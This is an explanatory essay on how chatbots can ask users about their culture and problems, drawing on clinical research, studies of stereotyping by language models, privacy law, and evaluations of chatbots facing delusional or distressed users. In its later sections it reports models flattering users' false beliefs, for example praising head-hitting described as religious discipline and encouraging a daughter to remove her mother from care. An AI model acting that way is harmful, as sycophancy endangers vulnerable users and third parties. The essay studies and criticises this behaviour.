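Luis, a hypothetical user, writes in English: "My dad is 81 and can't live on his own any more. My sister in Lima says he should stay with me. I'm exhausted. What should I do?"

A chatbot that answers from a default outlook tells Luis that he is allowed to put himself first, and explains how to compare care homes and set boundaries with his sister. A chatbot that infers a culture from "Lima" tells him that caring for parents is central to Latin American family life, and explains how to prepare a spare room and talk to his father about moving in. Both replies are polite and well organised, but Luis thanks the chatbot and closes the window because neither addresses his problem.

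A third chatbot writes, "That sounds exhausting. What's the hardest part right now? The advice would depend on whether you're trying to decide where he lives, get more help at home or sort things out with your sister." Luis answers, "He's been with me for a year and I want him here. It's the nights. He gets up four or five times and I start work at six."

His sister meant that their father should keep living with Luis, and Luis agrees. The chatbot suggests telling his father's doctor about the waking, since it may have a treatable cause, such as pain, medicines or a bladder problem. It also recommends a night light and a clear path to the bathroom. Before suggesting that Luis pay someone to sit with his father two nights a week, it asks, "Would your dad accept someone else in the house at night?" Luis says, "My cousin, yes. A stranger, never." The chatbot leaves out care agencies and helps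 him write a message to his cousin.

Luis took perhaps a minute to answer the two questions, and each answer changed the advice. The first and second chatbots would each have been right about some users, but a reply covering both of their guesses would still not have addressed the nights. The chatbot has to take the father's consent into account, whether he objects to strangers because of his culture or his character. In the workshops that Peters and colleagues held, families often made health decisions together, and a woman in Lima said that clinic staff ask older patients who come alone whether they have children. A chatbot that treats Luis as the only person involved could produce a plan that his father refuses on the first night.

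Asking works well in this example because Luis knows what is wrong and says so clearly. Another user might reply "everything" or "I just want some advice". The chatbot should then give its best answer, perhaps covering two possibilities, instead of rephrasing the question.

### AI systems that interview patients

Some developers are building systems for longer interviews, in which patients expect to answer questions. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother et al., 2026) describes how Google researchers trained a small Gemini model to carry out a psychiatric *intake*, the first assessment of a new patient. The model practised on simulated patients and received rewards based on a clinical checklist. In the main test, 32 psychiatrists played patients and typed their answers, holding back important facts until the model had earned their trust or asked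 the right question. Other psychiatrists compared these interviews with ones by the same model before training, and the trained model scored higher in 46 of 60 pairs.

The trained model also asked far more questions. It took 60 turns in a typical interview, compared with eight for the untrained one, so some of the gain may come from longer interviews. The biggest improvements were in gathering the medical history. Of the 18 clinical skills that the outside psychiatrists scored, only fostering the relationship showed no reliable improvement. The psychiatrists who played the patients were more positive about this, and said that the trained model had built rapport in 76.4% of interviews, compared with 56.4% for the untrained one. In a separate test with simulated patients, the trained model still left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of intakes.

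*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) analysed interviews in Persian with 101 volunteers, each randomly assigned to a model with simple instructions or to a more elaborate system. The elaborate system kept private notes on what it had covered, planned its next few questions, and had written guidance for awkward situations, such as using shorter questions with a guarded person and respecting a refusal. Two psychologists read the transcripts and judged whether they contained enough to suggest a diagnosis. The elaborate system agreed with them in 39 of its 49 interviews (79.6%) and the simple one in 34 of 52 (65.4%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

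A third system, from South Korea, interviews patients before they see a psychiatrist and gives the doctor a summary. According to KAIST's May 2026 press release, *Talking to AI before seeing a doctor*, the system obtained the key information within 30 minutes in most of its tests with 1,440 virtual patients. Its developers call it a "coachable apprentice" and leave diagnosis and treatment to the doctor. They acknowledge that it has trouble with subtle changes of emotion and with sensitive topics, which are a large part of what the CFI is for.

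All three systems ask about symptoms, history and medicines to diagnose a disease, whereas the CFI covers the patient's experience of illness. A model that is good at the first kind of interview may not be good at the second. No published trial appears to have tested a CFI led by an AI system.

Researchers have, however, used the CFI in a text chat with human interviewers. *Identity under threat* (Nemcová, Schreier and colleagues, 2026) describes 123 anonymous interviews with people who had sought help because they used child sexual abuse material. Trained interviewers asked the 16 questions and could add others from a prepared set when the answers were short. The chat reached people who would have been afraid to enter a clinic, and many wrote openly about shame and the loss of control. But anonymity did not make everyone candid. Some people played down their responsibility or gave answers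 that put them in a better light.

The 32 interviews that Nemcová and colleagues analysed lasted 2 hours and 7 minutes on average and filled about seven pages each. They took more than five times as long as the spoken version did in the field trial. Typing is slow, the interviewers had extra questions, and the subject was unusually hard to talk about, so other groups might need less time. Of the 229 people who completed the screening, 106 (46.3%) did not go on to the interview, even though they were already looking for help.

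The full interview is therefore a poor fit for everyday chat. It would better suit someone on a waiting list, who could answer a few questions at a time over several days and correct the summary before an appointment. A clinician would then read the answers and could act on them, which the chatbot cannot do alone.

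## Can asking offend, expose or stereotype the user?

A well-meant question about culture may embarrass or confuse someone. Their answer may lead the listener to treat them as a typical member of a group, and a record of it may reach people they never meant to tell. The evidence on embarrassment and confusion comes mostly from clinics, and much of it concerns questions 8 to 10 of the Cultural Formulation Interview (CFI), which are about identity and background.

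### Awkward questions about identity

For *The Cultural Formulation Interview* (2022), researchers spoke with 17 professionals in Danish mental health care and analysed 20 recorded interviews with migrant patients. Nine of the professionals had felt uncomfortable and unsure of themselves when they had to bring up culture in the interview. Eleven said that the abstract questions inhibited patients or led them to give short, stereotypical descriptions that were of little use. The researchers still concluded that the interview helped professionals understand their patients and work with them.

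Deshmukh and colleagues trace the embarrassment to the Danish setting, where "culture" can stand in for race. Clinicians feared that asking about culture would mark the patient as an outsider from the start. Swedish clinicians worried less about this because they could ask everyone the same questions, immigrant or not. The two countries differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that offence depends partly on who is asked. A chatbot that asks about background only when a user has a foreign name would single people out in the way the Danish clinicians feared.

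Patients who aren't offended by a question may still interpret it differently from how the clinician meant it. Wallin, DeMarinis and colleagues (2024), in *What information did the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interviews provide*, analysed clinicians' notes on 62 native Swedish speakers from the Stockholm trial. These patients mostly took the identity questions to be about their position in society. They talked about work and meeting expectations, and one said being a failure was part of their identity. Patients at the same clinics with other native languages talked about belonging, exclusion or being split between two cultures, according to *A qualitative analysis of the documentation of DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interviews*. A Swedish speaker who thinks the question is about her career may therefore never mention her religion.

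Some of the awkwardness may come from the clinicians and fade with practice. At the start of the Stockholm trial, they often left questions 6 to 10 until just before the last one, but later they used the intended order. Some people were also uncomfortable for reasons other than identity. In the earlier Stockholm survey by Wallin and colleagues, only two of the six patients who explained their discomfort mentioned identity or culture. Another found it painful to realise that the cause of the problem had to do with themselves. *Feasibility, Acceptability and Clinical Utility*, which covers a version of the interview for grief, describes a participant who became too distressed to continue with questions about what people close to them believe happens after death.

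People with more than one background may have had years of unwelcome questions. *Multiraciality and mental health* (Strand and Osanami Törngren, 2025) reviews research on people of mixed race or ethnicity, including people adopted by parents of a different race. Strangers and even health professionals ask them about their parents' relationship or press them to choose one identity. Some have learned to give a short, fixed answer that ends the conversation. A man who was born in Ethiopia but grew up with white Swedish parents might say "Ethiopian" because people expect it, although he has met hardly any other Ethiopians. The part of a person's identity that matters can also change with the situation.

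Strand and Osanami Törngren recommend taking such questions slowly, over several sessions if necessary. They base this on earlier research and clinical experience but have not tested it. A chatbot that can reasonably ask only one or two questions cannot follow this advice, which is a good reason for it not to begin with identity.

### Proposed rewordings

Wallin and colleagues suggest asking about a sense of belonging, which is less abstract than "identity", and doubt that combining identity and background in one question helps. A clinician in Mexico explained "culture" to patients with examples such as family roles, religion, work and where they lived. Danish clinicians also used examples but worried that their choices would bring in their own biases.

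Strand and Bäärnhielm (2021), in *Could the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview Hold Therapeutic Potential*, start from what patients want to find out about themselves. They would extend question 9 to ask patients which aspects of their background they need to explore to understand and improve their situation. This gives patients a reason to answer, but the longer question is at least as abstract as the original. They also suggest inviting patients at the start to say what questions they have about their situation, which is simpler and would suit a chatbot better.

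| Difficulty | Proposed change | Possible wording for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| "Identity" is abstract | Ask about belonging | "Who do you feel most at home with?" |
| One question covers both identity and background | Separate them | "Is anything in your life now making this harder?" |
| People don't know what counts as culture | Give varied examples | "Do family duties, your job or your faith come into this?" |
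| The purpose is unclear | Start from the person's own questions | "What would you most like to understand about this?" |

These proposals are based on clinicians' experience and researchers' interpretation of patients' answers. Comparing them directly with the original wording would show whether they are better.

### What patients feared a clinician would misunderstand

Clinicians can also be too careful. Deshmukh and colleagues report that some avoided asking about culture, family support, guilt or shame because they feared seeming to stigmatise the patient. During the field trial, some clinicians expected patients to refuse the last question, about misunderstandings, or to be too polite to answer it honestly.

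*If You Don't Ask, They Don't Tell* examines how 27 new patients answered the final version of this question. They attended Flushing Hospital, the clinic in Queens where researchers also tried out the Engagement Aid. All but two were Latino, Black or Asian, and the two social workers who interviewed them were white. Twelve patients raised concerns about trusting clinicians, ten had no concerns, three had mixed feelings and two were unsure.

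A 28-year-old woman had left therapy because she felt her therapist did not understand her poverty. A religious 67-year-old woman feared that a non-believer would think she was "off the wall". A 51-year-old American man suspected that clinicians from stricter countries thought Americans were spoiled. An ethnicity box on a form would not have revealed these worries.

The numbers are only a rough guide because the patients were a small group of volunteers at one clinic. The researchers counted even mild doubts as mistrust, such as one woman's feeling that women are better listeners. They may also have missed some mistrust, because eight of the ten patients without concerns simply said "no" and the social worker moved on, so some may have hidden doubts out of politeness. But the question did not cause the refusals that clinicians had feared. Eight of the twelve mistrustful patients talked at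 least partly about earlier clinicians, which is easier than criticising the person in the room. A chatbot could similarly ask, "Has advice about this ever missed the point for you?"

### Starting with the problem

A question about the problem avoids several of these difficulties, because its purpose is obvious and everyone is asked it. The woman who left therapy could have brought up money as soon as someone asked what was making things hard. A question about her ethnicity would have left her to work out what it had to do with her depression or anxiety, and whether the listener already had a theory about it.

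The CFI already begins with the problem, but patients still have trouble when they reach question 8, so the order of questions is not a complete solution. A chatbot can also leave identity out unless the user's account makes it relevant. If a woman writes that her parents will never accept her boyfriend, the chatbot can ask what they object to. She may name his religion or something else, such as his debts.

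If a chatbot asks about the problem first, some people will not mention an important subject because nobody else has raised it. Strand and Osanami Törngren describe a small pilot in Swedish eating disorder care, where participants said the Cultural Formulation Interview (CFI) helped them talk about racism. The young adults who designed a chatbot on the US West Coast also wanted it to ask about identity. For users like these, the chatbot could follow its first question with an open invitation, such as "Is how other people treat you part of this?" Developers could test the order by randomly giving users either a problem question or an identity question first, then comparing how many answer, how many leave, and how well the advice suits those who stay.

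### How a profile pulls answers towards the group

Even when a user answers willingly, a model may treat the answer much as a clinician with a trait list would. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested this on seven models with data from 1,000 people who had taken part in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. For each person, the models answered 55 of the survey's questions under three conditions:

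- They knew nothing about the person.
- They had a profile with the person's age, education, occupation, continent, economic status and immigration status.
- They had a conversation about careers or investments, in which a simulated user with the same profile revealed such facts along the way.

The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between a model's answers and the real person's. They measured lost individuality with what they call the homogenization rate:

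rate = share of people for whom *d*(model's answers, group's centre) < *d*(person's own answers, group's centre)

The group's centre is the median answer to each question among people who share an attribute, such as an age group. The distance *d* is the square root of the summed squared differences between a set of answers and those medians. Suppose a group's median answers to two questions are 3 and 5, and one member answers 6 and 9. Her distance from the centre is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the model answers 4 and 5 on her behalf, its distance is 1, so she counts towards the rate because the model is closer to the centre than she is. Another real member of the group would be closer than a given person about half the time, so the human baseline is 50%.

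| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, career / investment conversation | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
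| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate, but the homogenization rate averaged 66.2% with a profile and 43.8% with a conversation. To test whether the pull had anything to do with the groups, the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times. In the five models that became more accurate, the real labels produced a significantly stronger pull than the shuffled ones on all six attributes.

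Much of this pull is unavoidable. If a model knows only that someone is a 45-year-old graduate, its safest guess is what such people usually say, because the profile contains no information about how this graduate differs from others. Even a perfect forecaster with only that profile would give the same answer for every 45-year-old graduate, and its homogenization rate would be close to 100%.

However, not all of it is sensible forecasting. Five of the seven models also exaggerated the differences between groups, and Qwen2.5-7B moved towards the group even though this made it less accurate.

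### Intake forms and conversations

Zhong and colleagues conclude that systems should build up a history of conversations with a person instead of a set of demographic labels. They argue that a compact profile leads the model to retrieve a group stereotype, while a conversation surrounds the same facts with individual detail. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate fell from 80.8% with a profile to 32.4% with a conversation, but its accuracy fell below what it had achieved with no information about the person. The same happened to the accuracy of three other models. A lower homogenization rate therefore does not mean that a model understands someone better, since a model that answered at random would also end up far from the group's centre.

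The way the researchers made the conversations probably explains this. The simulated users had the real person's profile but apparently not that person's survey answers, so they invented the individual details and could not reveal how the person differed from the group. The researchers also tested four of the models on 80 real conversations, and three moved significantly further from the group's centre than they did with a profile. This part of the study measured only the distance from the group, not whether the models had moved closer to the person.

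The experiment is thus better evidence against demographic forms than for conversation. What people reveal probably matters more than whether they use a form or a chat. A chat that collects age, job and continent may provide less individual information than a form that asks what someone has tried and what they want to avoid. One or two turns may also be too few to weaken a model's pull towards the group. GPT-5.1's pull weakened only at the full five turns, DeepSeek-V3's weakened from the first, and Qwen2.5-72B's did not weaken within five.

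Some evidence suggests that telling a model about a group makes its answers worse. The profile reduced accuracy for the two smallest models. Zhong and colleagues also cite Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025), who found that models adapt their answers in stereotyped ways after only indirect hints about a user's background. The international student whom ChatGPT treated as an immigrant had the same problem. But findings about survey answers may not apply to advice, and one poor reply is little evidence of how often this happens. Developers could repeat Xie and colleagues' blind comparison with everyday requests in which culture plays little part.

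A system that saves more about its users will not necessarily treat them more as individuals, and could homogenize them more. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 some of a person's values as a stored "memory" alongside the profile, its homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. However, they tested only one model, and the stored values were related to the person's demographics.

### What a stored answer reveals

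Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of sensitive personal data, including data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, religious beliefs or political opinions, and data about health or sexual orientation. Companies may process such data only if a listed exception applies. For a general-purpose chatbot, the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent.

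The protection also covers indirect clues. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law under which an official website published the names of some people's partners. A partner's name can reveal sexual orientation, so the court held that Article 9 applied. In a 2023 case about Meta, the owner of Facebook, the court added that Article 9 applies even if the information is wrong. A company therefore can't avoid the law by guessing instead of asking. If it stores "probably Catholic" next to a user's name, it holds data about religion, and the user may not know this.

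Useful answers to the CFI's questions often contain sensitive personal information. Teresa, the hospital cleaner, mentioned her low mood, her lapsed churchgoing and her mother's illness. Luis told his chatbot how often his father gets up at night, which his father had not agreed to. Any question about relatives' views or illnesses will bring in people who are not part of the conversation.

The main difficulty with chatbot memory is that consent covers only a specific purpose. A user who says she is fasting for Ramadan so that she can get a meal plan has not agreed to let the company keep the fact for next year, train a model on it or pass it on. Under the GDPR, she must be able to withdraw consent as easily as she gave it. The company may keep only what it needs for the stated purpose, and she can ask it to show her the data it holds, correct it and, in many cases, erase it. A company whose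 system uses her answer for one reply and then discards it has far fewer of these duties than one that builds a permanent profile.

### The sale of Character.AI

Teresa's clinician was bound by professional confidentiality and could promise not to tell her manager anything without her permission. Chatbot users depend much more on a company's promises, and the company may not survive. Character.AI, an AI companion service, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, Futurism, October 2026). Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of what its users had written (*42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, TechSpot, November 2026).

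In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), confirms that user data will move to the buyer with the service, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

Users did not choose the buyer when they wrote their chats, although it may look after the chats well. A privacy policy offers limited protection, because a US bankruptcy court can approve a sale of customers' personal data even if the company had promised not to transfer them, as long as an independent ombudsman has had the chance to advise and no other law forbids the sale. The buyer cannot acquire data that the company never collected or has already deleted.

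### Letting users skip, see and delete

Questions about sensitive subjects should be optional, and a user who skips one should still get the best answer the chatbot can give without it. The chatbot can often ask for the practical fact it needs instead of the category behind it. To plan a meal, for example, it can ask what the guests won't eat instead of which religion they follow. "No pork or alcohol" may still hint at a religion, but it reveals less than naming one. Asking this way also reduces stereotyping, because the model gets a specific preference instead of a label from which to infer others.

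If a system remembers answers, it should show the user the exact words it proposes to save and let them change or refuse the entry. The man born in Ethiopia could then correct "prefers Ethiopian traditions" before it affected years of advice. But a husband or parent who picks up the phone can read the saved entries too, so users also need a way to have a conversation that leaves no record.

Deletion has to cover the original chat, any summary of it and any labels the system has inferred. If a company removes only the memory entry, the same fact may remain in the chat it came from. Removing it from a model that has already trained on the chat is much harder, so the company should ask for permission before training. Automatic expiry would protect people who never open the settings and remove answers that are no longer true.

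If Teresa were using such a chatbot, it could offer to remember "sleeps in the mornings" and save nothing about her mother, her faith or her mood. It would then avoid suggesting morning appointments. If the company later went bankrupt, a buyer would learn only that she sleeps in the mornings.

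## What should an AI system do when a user's explanation may be harmful or false?

A chatbot that asks users how they see a problem will sometimes get an answer that is false or would hurt somebody if the user acted on it. Understanding an explanation means being able to restate it in a way the user would accept. Working within it means using the user's words and fitting practical advice to them. Endorsing it means agreeing that it is true. The doctors in Boston who treated the man with "wind" understood his explanation and worked within it without endorsing it.

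### The LEARN sequence

*A Teaching Framework for Cross-cultural Health Care* (Berlin and Fowkes, 1983) gave family doctors a sequence for keeping these apart, called LEARN: listen, explain, acknowledge, recommend, negotiate. Ohio State University's handout for health workers, *The LEARN Communication Model*, describes what to do at each step. Suppose a man with high blood pressure takes his tablets only on some days.

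1. **Listen.** The clinician asks what he thinks causes the problem and what would help. He says that worry heats his blood, so he takes a tablet when he feels hot. The clinician does not correct him yet.
2. **Explain.** The clinician gives the medical view in terms he can follow: his pressure can be high on days when he feels nothing. Instead of asking whether he understands, the clinician asks what he would do with his tablets on a cool day.
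3. **Acknowledge.** The clinician says where the two accounts agree and where they differ. Both include worry, but they differ on whether he can feel his blood pressure. If a patient's own plan would do harm, the clinician explains the consequences and tries to make the safer plan more attractive.
4. **Recommend.** The clinician suggests a tablet every day, and a daily walk to ease the worry.
5. **Negotiate.** He agrees to try this for a month and to measure his pressure at home on hot and cool days.

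The clinician gives their own view of the illness before recommending anything, so the man cannot mistake interest in his explanation for agreement with it. Berlin and Fowkes report that clinicians who used the sequence communicated better and that patients more readily accepted the clinicians' plans. Other researchers have seldom tested it. *Health workforce cultural competency interventions*, a review of training studies, found only two studies that used both LEARN and Kleinman's explanatory models.

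### A dead mother's voice

High blood pressure is an easy case because measuring it with a cuff can settle the disagreement. Marek, a hypothetical user, writes: "My mum died in March. Most evenings I hear her tell me to lock the back door. My aunt says she's watching over us. Am I going mad?"

Kamp, Steffen and colleagues (2020), in *Sensory and Quasi-Sensory Experiences of the Deceased in Bereavement*, reviewed studies in which 47% to 82% of bereaved people had seen, heard or otherwise sensed the person who died. Elsaesser, Roe and colleagues (2021), in *The phenomenology and impact of hallucinations concerning the deceased*, surveyed 991 people who had such an experience. The experience comforted 73.4% of them and made the person's absence more painful for 11.9%. The researchers recruited partly through forums devoted to the subject, so the survey probably overstates how often the experience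 comforts people.

Culture affects how people react to these experiences. According to a review by Kamp and colleagues, the Navajo may fear them, while some Catholic Mexican American families see the dead relative as a guardian angel. But the review also describes a highly distressing case from Japan, where many families keep an altar and talk to their dead.

A chatbot could mistake ordinary grief for an illness. This would frighten Marek and might teach him to keep quiet. When the British doctor Rees interviewed widowed patients about fifty years ago, only 27.7% of those who had sensed their dead spouse had told anyone, partly because they feared ridicule. Professionals make this mistake too. In *Gauteng mental healthcare providers' understanding of cultural and religious illnesses*, a South African psychiatric nurse cites seeing a dead grandfather speak as an example of a hallucination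 that shows illness. Carreño Glaria (2025), in *The misdiagnose of psychosis and its implications in some cultures*, warns of similar misdiagnoses among people whom Doctors Without Borders treated in South Sudan and Chad, some of whom had hallucinations after violence or displacement. Specialists who ask about culture have revised some diagnoses of psychosis.

The opposite mistake is to treat an illness as a custom. If the voice told Marek to join his mother and he had stopped eating, accepting his aunt's explanation could delay urgent treatment. An experience that is familiar in someone's community can still be part of an illness in that person. Kamp and colleagues mention a case in which a dead person's voice was persistent and severely abusive.

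Some features of hearing a dead person's voice make illness a less likely explanation. Bereaved people usually recognise the voice, and they know that the person has died and that others may not hear it. Voices in psychosis are more often anonymous. But Kamp and colleagues found no study that had directly examined how experiences of the dead relate to psychosis, so a chatbot should not use these features as a test for illness.

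### What a clinician would check

| What matters | What a chatbot could ask Marek | What it could not verify |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | "How do you feel when you hear her?" | Whether his face and voice match his words |
| Functioning | "Are you sleeping, eating and getting to work?" | Whether a relative or colleague would agree |
| Danger | "Does she ever tell you to hurt yourself or anyone else?" | Whether he is hiding a plan, or has the means to carry it out |
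| What others find ordinary | "Would people close to you find this strange?" | What his aunt thinks, or whether others in the community share her view |
| Earlier problems | "Did you hear voices before she died?" | His medical history |

The chatbot could tell Marek that many bereaved people hear someone they have lost, then ask how he feels when it happens and whether the voice ever tells him to do anything dangerous. It should not send him all five questions. Suppose he answers that the voice is mostly comforting and only mentions the door, and that he is sleeping well. The chatbot can say that this sounds like a common part of grief, and that he should see a doctor if the voice turns hostile, starts giving other orders or keeps him awake. It can add that many people find his aunt's explanation comforting, without saying whether his mother is really there.

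If Marek writes instead that she is asking him to come to her, the chatbot should ask directly whether he is thinking of killing himself and help him reach a crisis service and someone who can stay with him. It doesn't need to decide what the voice is, because the danger is the same whether he calls it a spirit, a symptom or a memory.

### How asking can turn into agreeing

*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, makes harmful or false explanations harder for chatbots to handle than for clinicians. It comes partly from training on human preferences, since people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. When a chatbot asks how a user sees a problem, the user's explanation stays in its context for the rest of the conversation, and the chatbot may start to treat it as fact.

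A clinician who has doubts can ask a relative, but a chatbot usually has only the user's account, and the user can describe any belief as cultural. Psychiatry gives this defence some support. *Characteristics of Recurrent Visions of the Nonphysical World Among Cognitively Unimpaired Elders*, a study of the Ojibwe, explains that a hallucination counts as a sign of illness only if it is not a normal part of the person's culture or belief system. A chatbot that accepts the word "culture" without asking anything further gives up its main way of telling a normal cultural experience from a sign of illness.

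The user may trust the chatbot too much. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) review evidence in *The Agony of Opacity* that acute distress makes people more willing to accept new information as fact and act on it, especially when it seems to come from an authority. Therapists usually begin by explaining their role and its limits, but most people drift into telling a chatbot about their distress without that introduction.

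Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, measured how far models go along with false beliefs. They simulated 4,200 conversations between six chatbots and users whose distress grew until they mentioned harming themselves or others. Each user had two versions, one with a delusion and one without. In the delusional version, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller models in 53% to 61%.

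When asked to rate users' distress, the weaker models recognised it about equally often whether or not the user had a delusion, but some failed to act on it. During the most dangerous part of the conversation, one small model, OLMo-3-7B, suggested outside help in 37.2% of replies to users without a delusion and 8.3% of replies to users with one.

Long runs of replies that accepted the user's premises correlated with fewer suggestions of help when there was a delusion (−0.44), but with slightly more when there was none (+0.26). Emotional validation did not show this contrast. These correlations cannot prove that accepting the premises made the systems suggest help less often, but they suggest that developers need to worry more about agreement than about warmth. When a simulated user who was self-harming said they wanted to be understood, not fixed, GPT-5.5 separated the two by replying, "I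 can understand that without agreeing that you should keep hurting yourself."

### Both mistakes in the same experiment

One simulated user in the experiment was a 26-year-old man from a Somali family in Minneapolis who hit his forehead until it throbbed and compared this to the discipline of the prophets. OLMo-3-7B called it "a beautiful and profound way to look at it". When the same man described hitting his head without mentioning religion, the model urged him to call someone. In the religious version, he had also said he no longer needed to go to the mosque to learn such things. A clinician might have asked what people at the mosque would think of the practice, and perhaps learned that they would be alarmed.

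Another simulated user, a Latina former teacher, wanted to treat her sick mother with sage smoke and lavender oil. Llama-3.1-8B classified this as a religious delusion and asked what made her think the doctors were giving up on her mother. Aquilina and colleagues regard the situation as an ordinary family disagreement. But her message said she wanted the remedies *instead* of the hospital's medicine, so there was a danger to discuss. The chatbot could have asked whether the hospital would allow the sage and oil alongside the medicine, without questioning her beliefs.

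Llama-3.1-8B wrongly detected delusions in 62% of the messages it checked from users who had no delusions. Suppose it had the same false alarm rate with 1,000 people who had heard a dead relative's voice, 20 of whom had a psychotic illness. Even if it caught all 20, it would also flag about 608 of the other 980, so only about 3% of the people it flagged would have a psychotic illness. With a false alarm rate of 5%, that share would still be only about 29%. When such a detector flags someone, an AI system therefore has reason to ask another question, but not to tell the person that they are deluded.

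The weaker models supported delusions less often when they were told to check for them and also wrote themselves advice on how to respond. Checking only for distress did not have this effect.

### Stress tests and real conversations

The broadest of these tests is SIM-VAIL, which Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. They paired each of five vulnerabilities, including psychosis, mania and depression, with each of six things a user might want, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. A language model played the 30 users. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

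Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania, and rose as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, while Grok 4 had the worst. Claude models had played the users and done the scoring, so the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest.

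Mistakes also tended to persist. When the researchers replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, its replies over the next five turns were safer too, though only by about 0.4 points. This suggests that a chatbot that elicits beliefs should state any disagreement early, as LEARN recommends, instead of waiting for a crisis.

The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns against reading the scores as estimates of how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures. The scoring is also uncertain. Across 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, the correlation was 0.49 between a clinician and the scoring model, and 0.41 between two clinicians. In *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, the therapist epachesky writes that the biggest disagreements in another test, VERA-MH, were over replies that one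 clinician called "best practice" and another thought had high potential for harm.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The researchers gave each model part of a conversation, had it write the next reply, and counted behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. The rate of delusion-related behaviour was 86.2% in the original conversations, 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. The original figure is inflated because the researchers chose the worst passages. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, had a rate of only 50.3% when it answered again.

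When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation. A ten-turn test could therefore underestimate the risk to someone who talks to a chatbot every night.

None of these tests was designed to measure whether models can tell a custom from an illness. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that their users do not capture cultural variation. In *Public Health Risk Management, Policy, and Ethical Imperatives*, Ohu, Burrell and Jones (2025) argue that chatbots often miss distress that people express in metaphors, particularly non-Western ones. A chatbot that fails to recognise an idiom of distress may overlook a danger even if it never agrees with a false belief. Researchers also know little about what happens to people after these conversations. Morrin et al. (2026) propose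 measuring whether users become more certain of a belief, and how they sleep and behave afterwards.

### Replies that suit most people

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than sycophancy. Language models produce replies that are likely given their training data. These usually suit a typical user, but a psychiatric patient may understand the same words very differently. If someone writes, "The cartel is after me. What should I do?", the typical reply advises them to contact the police or hide. This is sensible advice for someone threatened by criminals, but it could strengthen the fears of someone with paranoid schizophrenia.

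Telling the model to be truthful would not solve this, because it cannot verify whether the cartel is real. Even if a belief were clearly false, that would not settle how the model should respond. Depending on the patient, psychiatrists may acknowledge what a delusion means to them, question it, or steer the conversation elsewhere, but they generally avoid pretending to believe it. They decide partly from the patient's tone, expression and history, most of which are unavailable to a chatbot.

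Garcia and colleagues conclude that developers can reduce the risk but not eliminate it. They are right that two people who need different replies may send the same message. But their argument does not show how large the remaining risk is, and the gap between 5% and 61% in the experiment by Aquilina and colleagues suggests that developers can reduce the risk a great deal. A chatbot could also make the opposite mistake and fail someone whose life is in danger because it suspects paranoia. It could instead ask, "Are you safe right now, and what has happened?" This question suits both people, and the answer may help to tell them apart.

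### When somebody else could get hurt

A user's false explanation can also endanger someone else. In another conversation from *Lost in Delusion*, a woman believed that carers were poisoning her mother and planned to take her out of the facility against medical advice. The mother was not in the conversation, so she could not say what she wanted. One model called the daughter a "guardian of the unseen" and encouraged her. When it first checked for delusions and wrote advice for itself, the same model urged her to speak to a professional before doing anything irreversible.

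An AI system that responds well to one kind of danger may not respond well to another. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 discouraged violence less often when it had more of the earlier conversation. The published tests provide little evidence about coercion within families, where the user may not be ill and the belief may be widely shared.

Suppose a father writes that parents in his family choose their children's spouses, and that he wants to make his 19-year-old daughter accept a match she has refused. A chatbot can ask what worries him about her refusal, and help him tell her why the match matters to him and find out what she objects to. To learn whether she can say no, it should also ask, "What will happen if she still refuses?" It should not help him threaten her, hide her passport or stop her from leaving. It doesn't need to decide whether arranged marriage is a good custom, because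 many people freely agree to one.

The father's answer may be false, and the chatbot cannot speak to the daughter alone, as a clinician might. It should therefore give only help that would be acceptable even if he were hiding something. For example, it could help him write an honest letter but should not help him track her phone.

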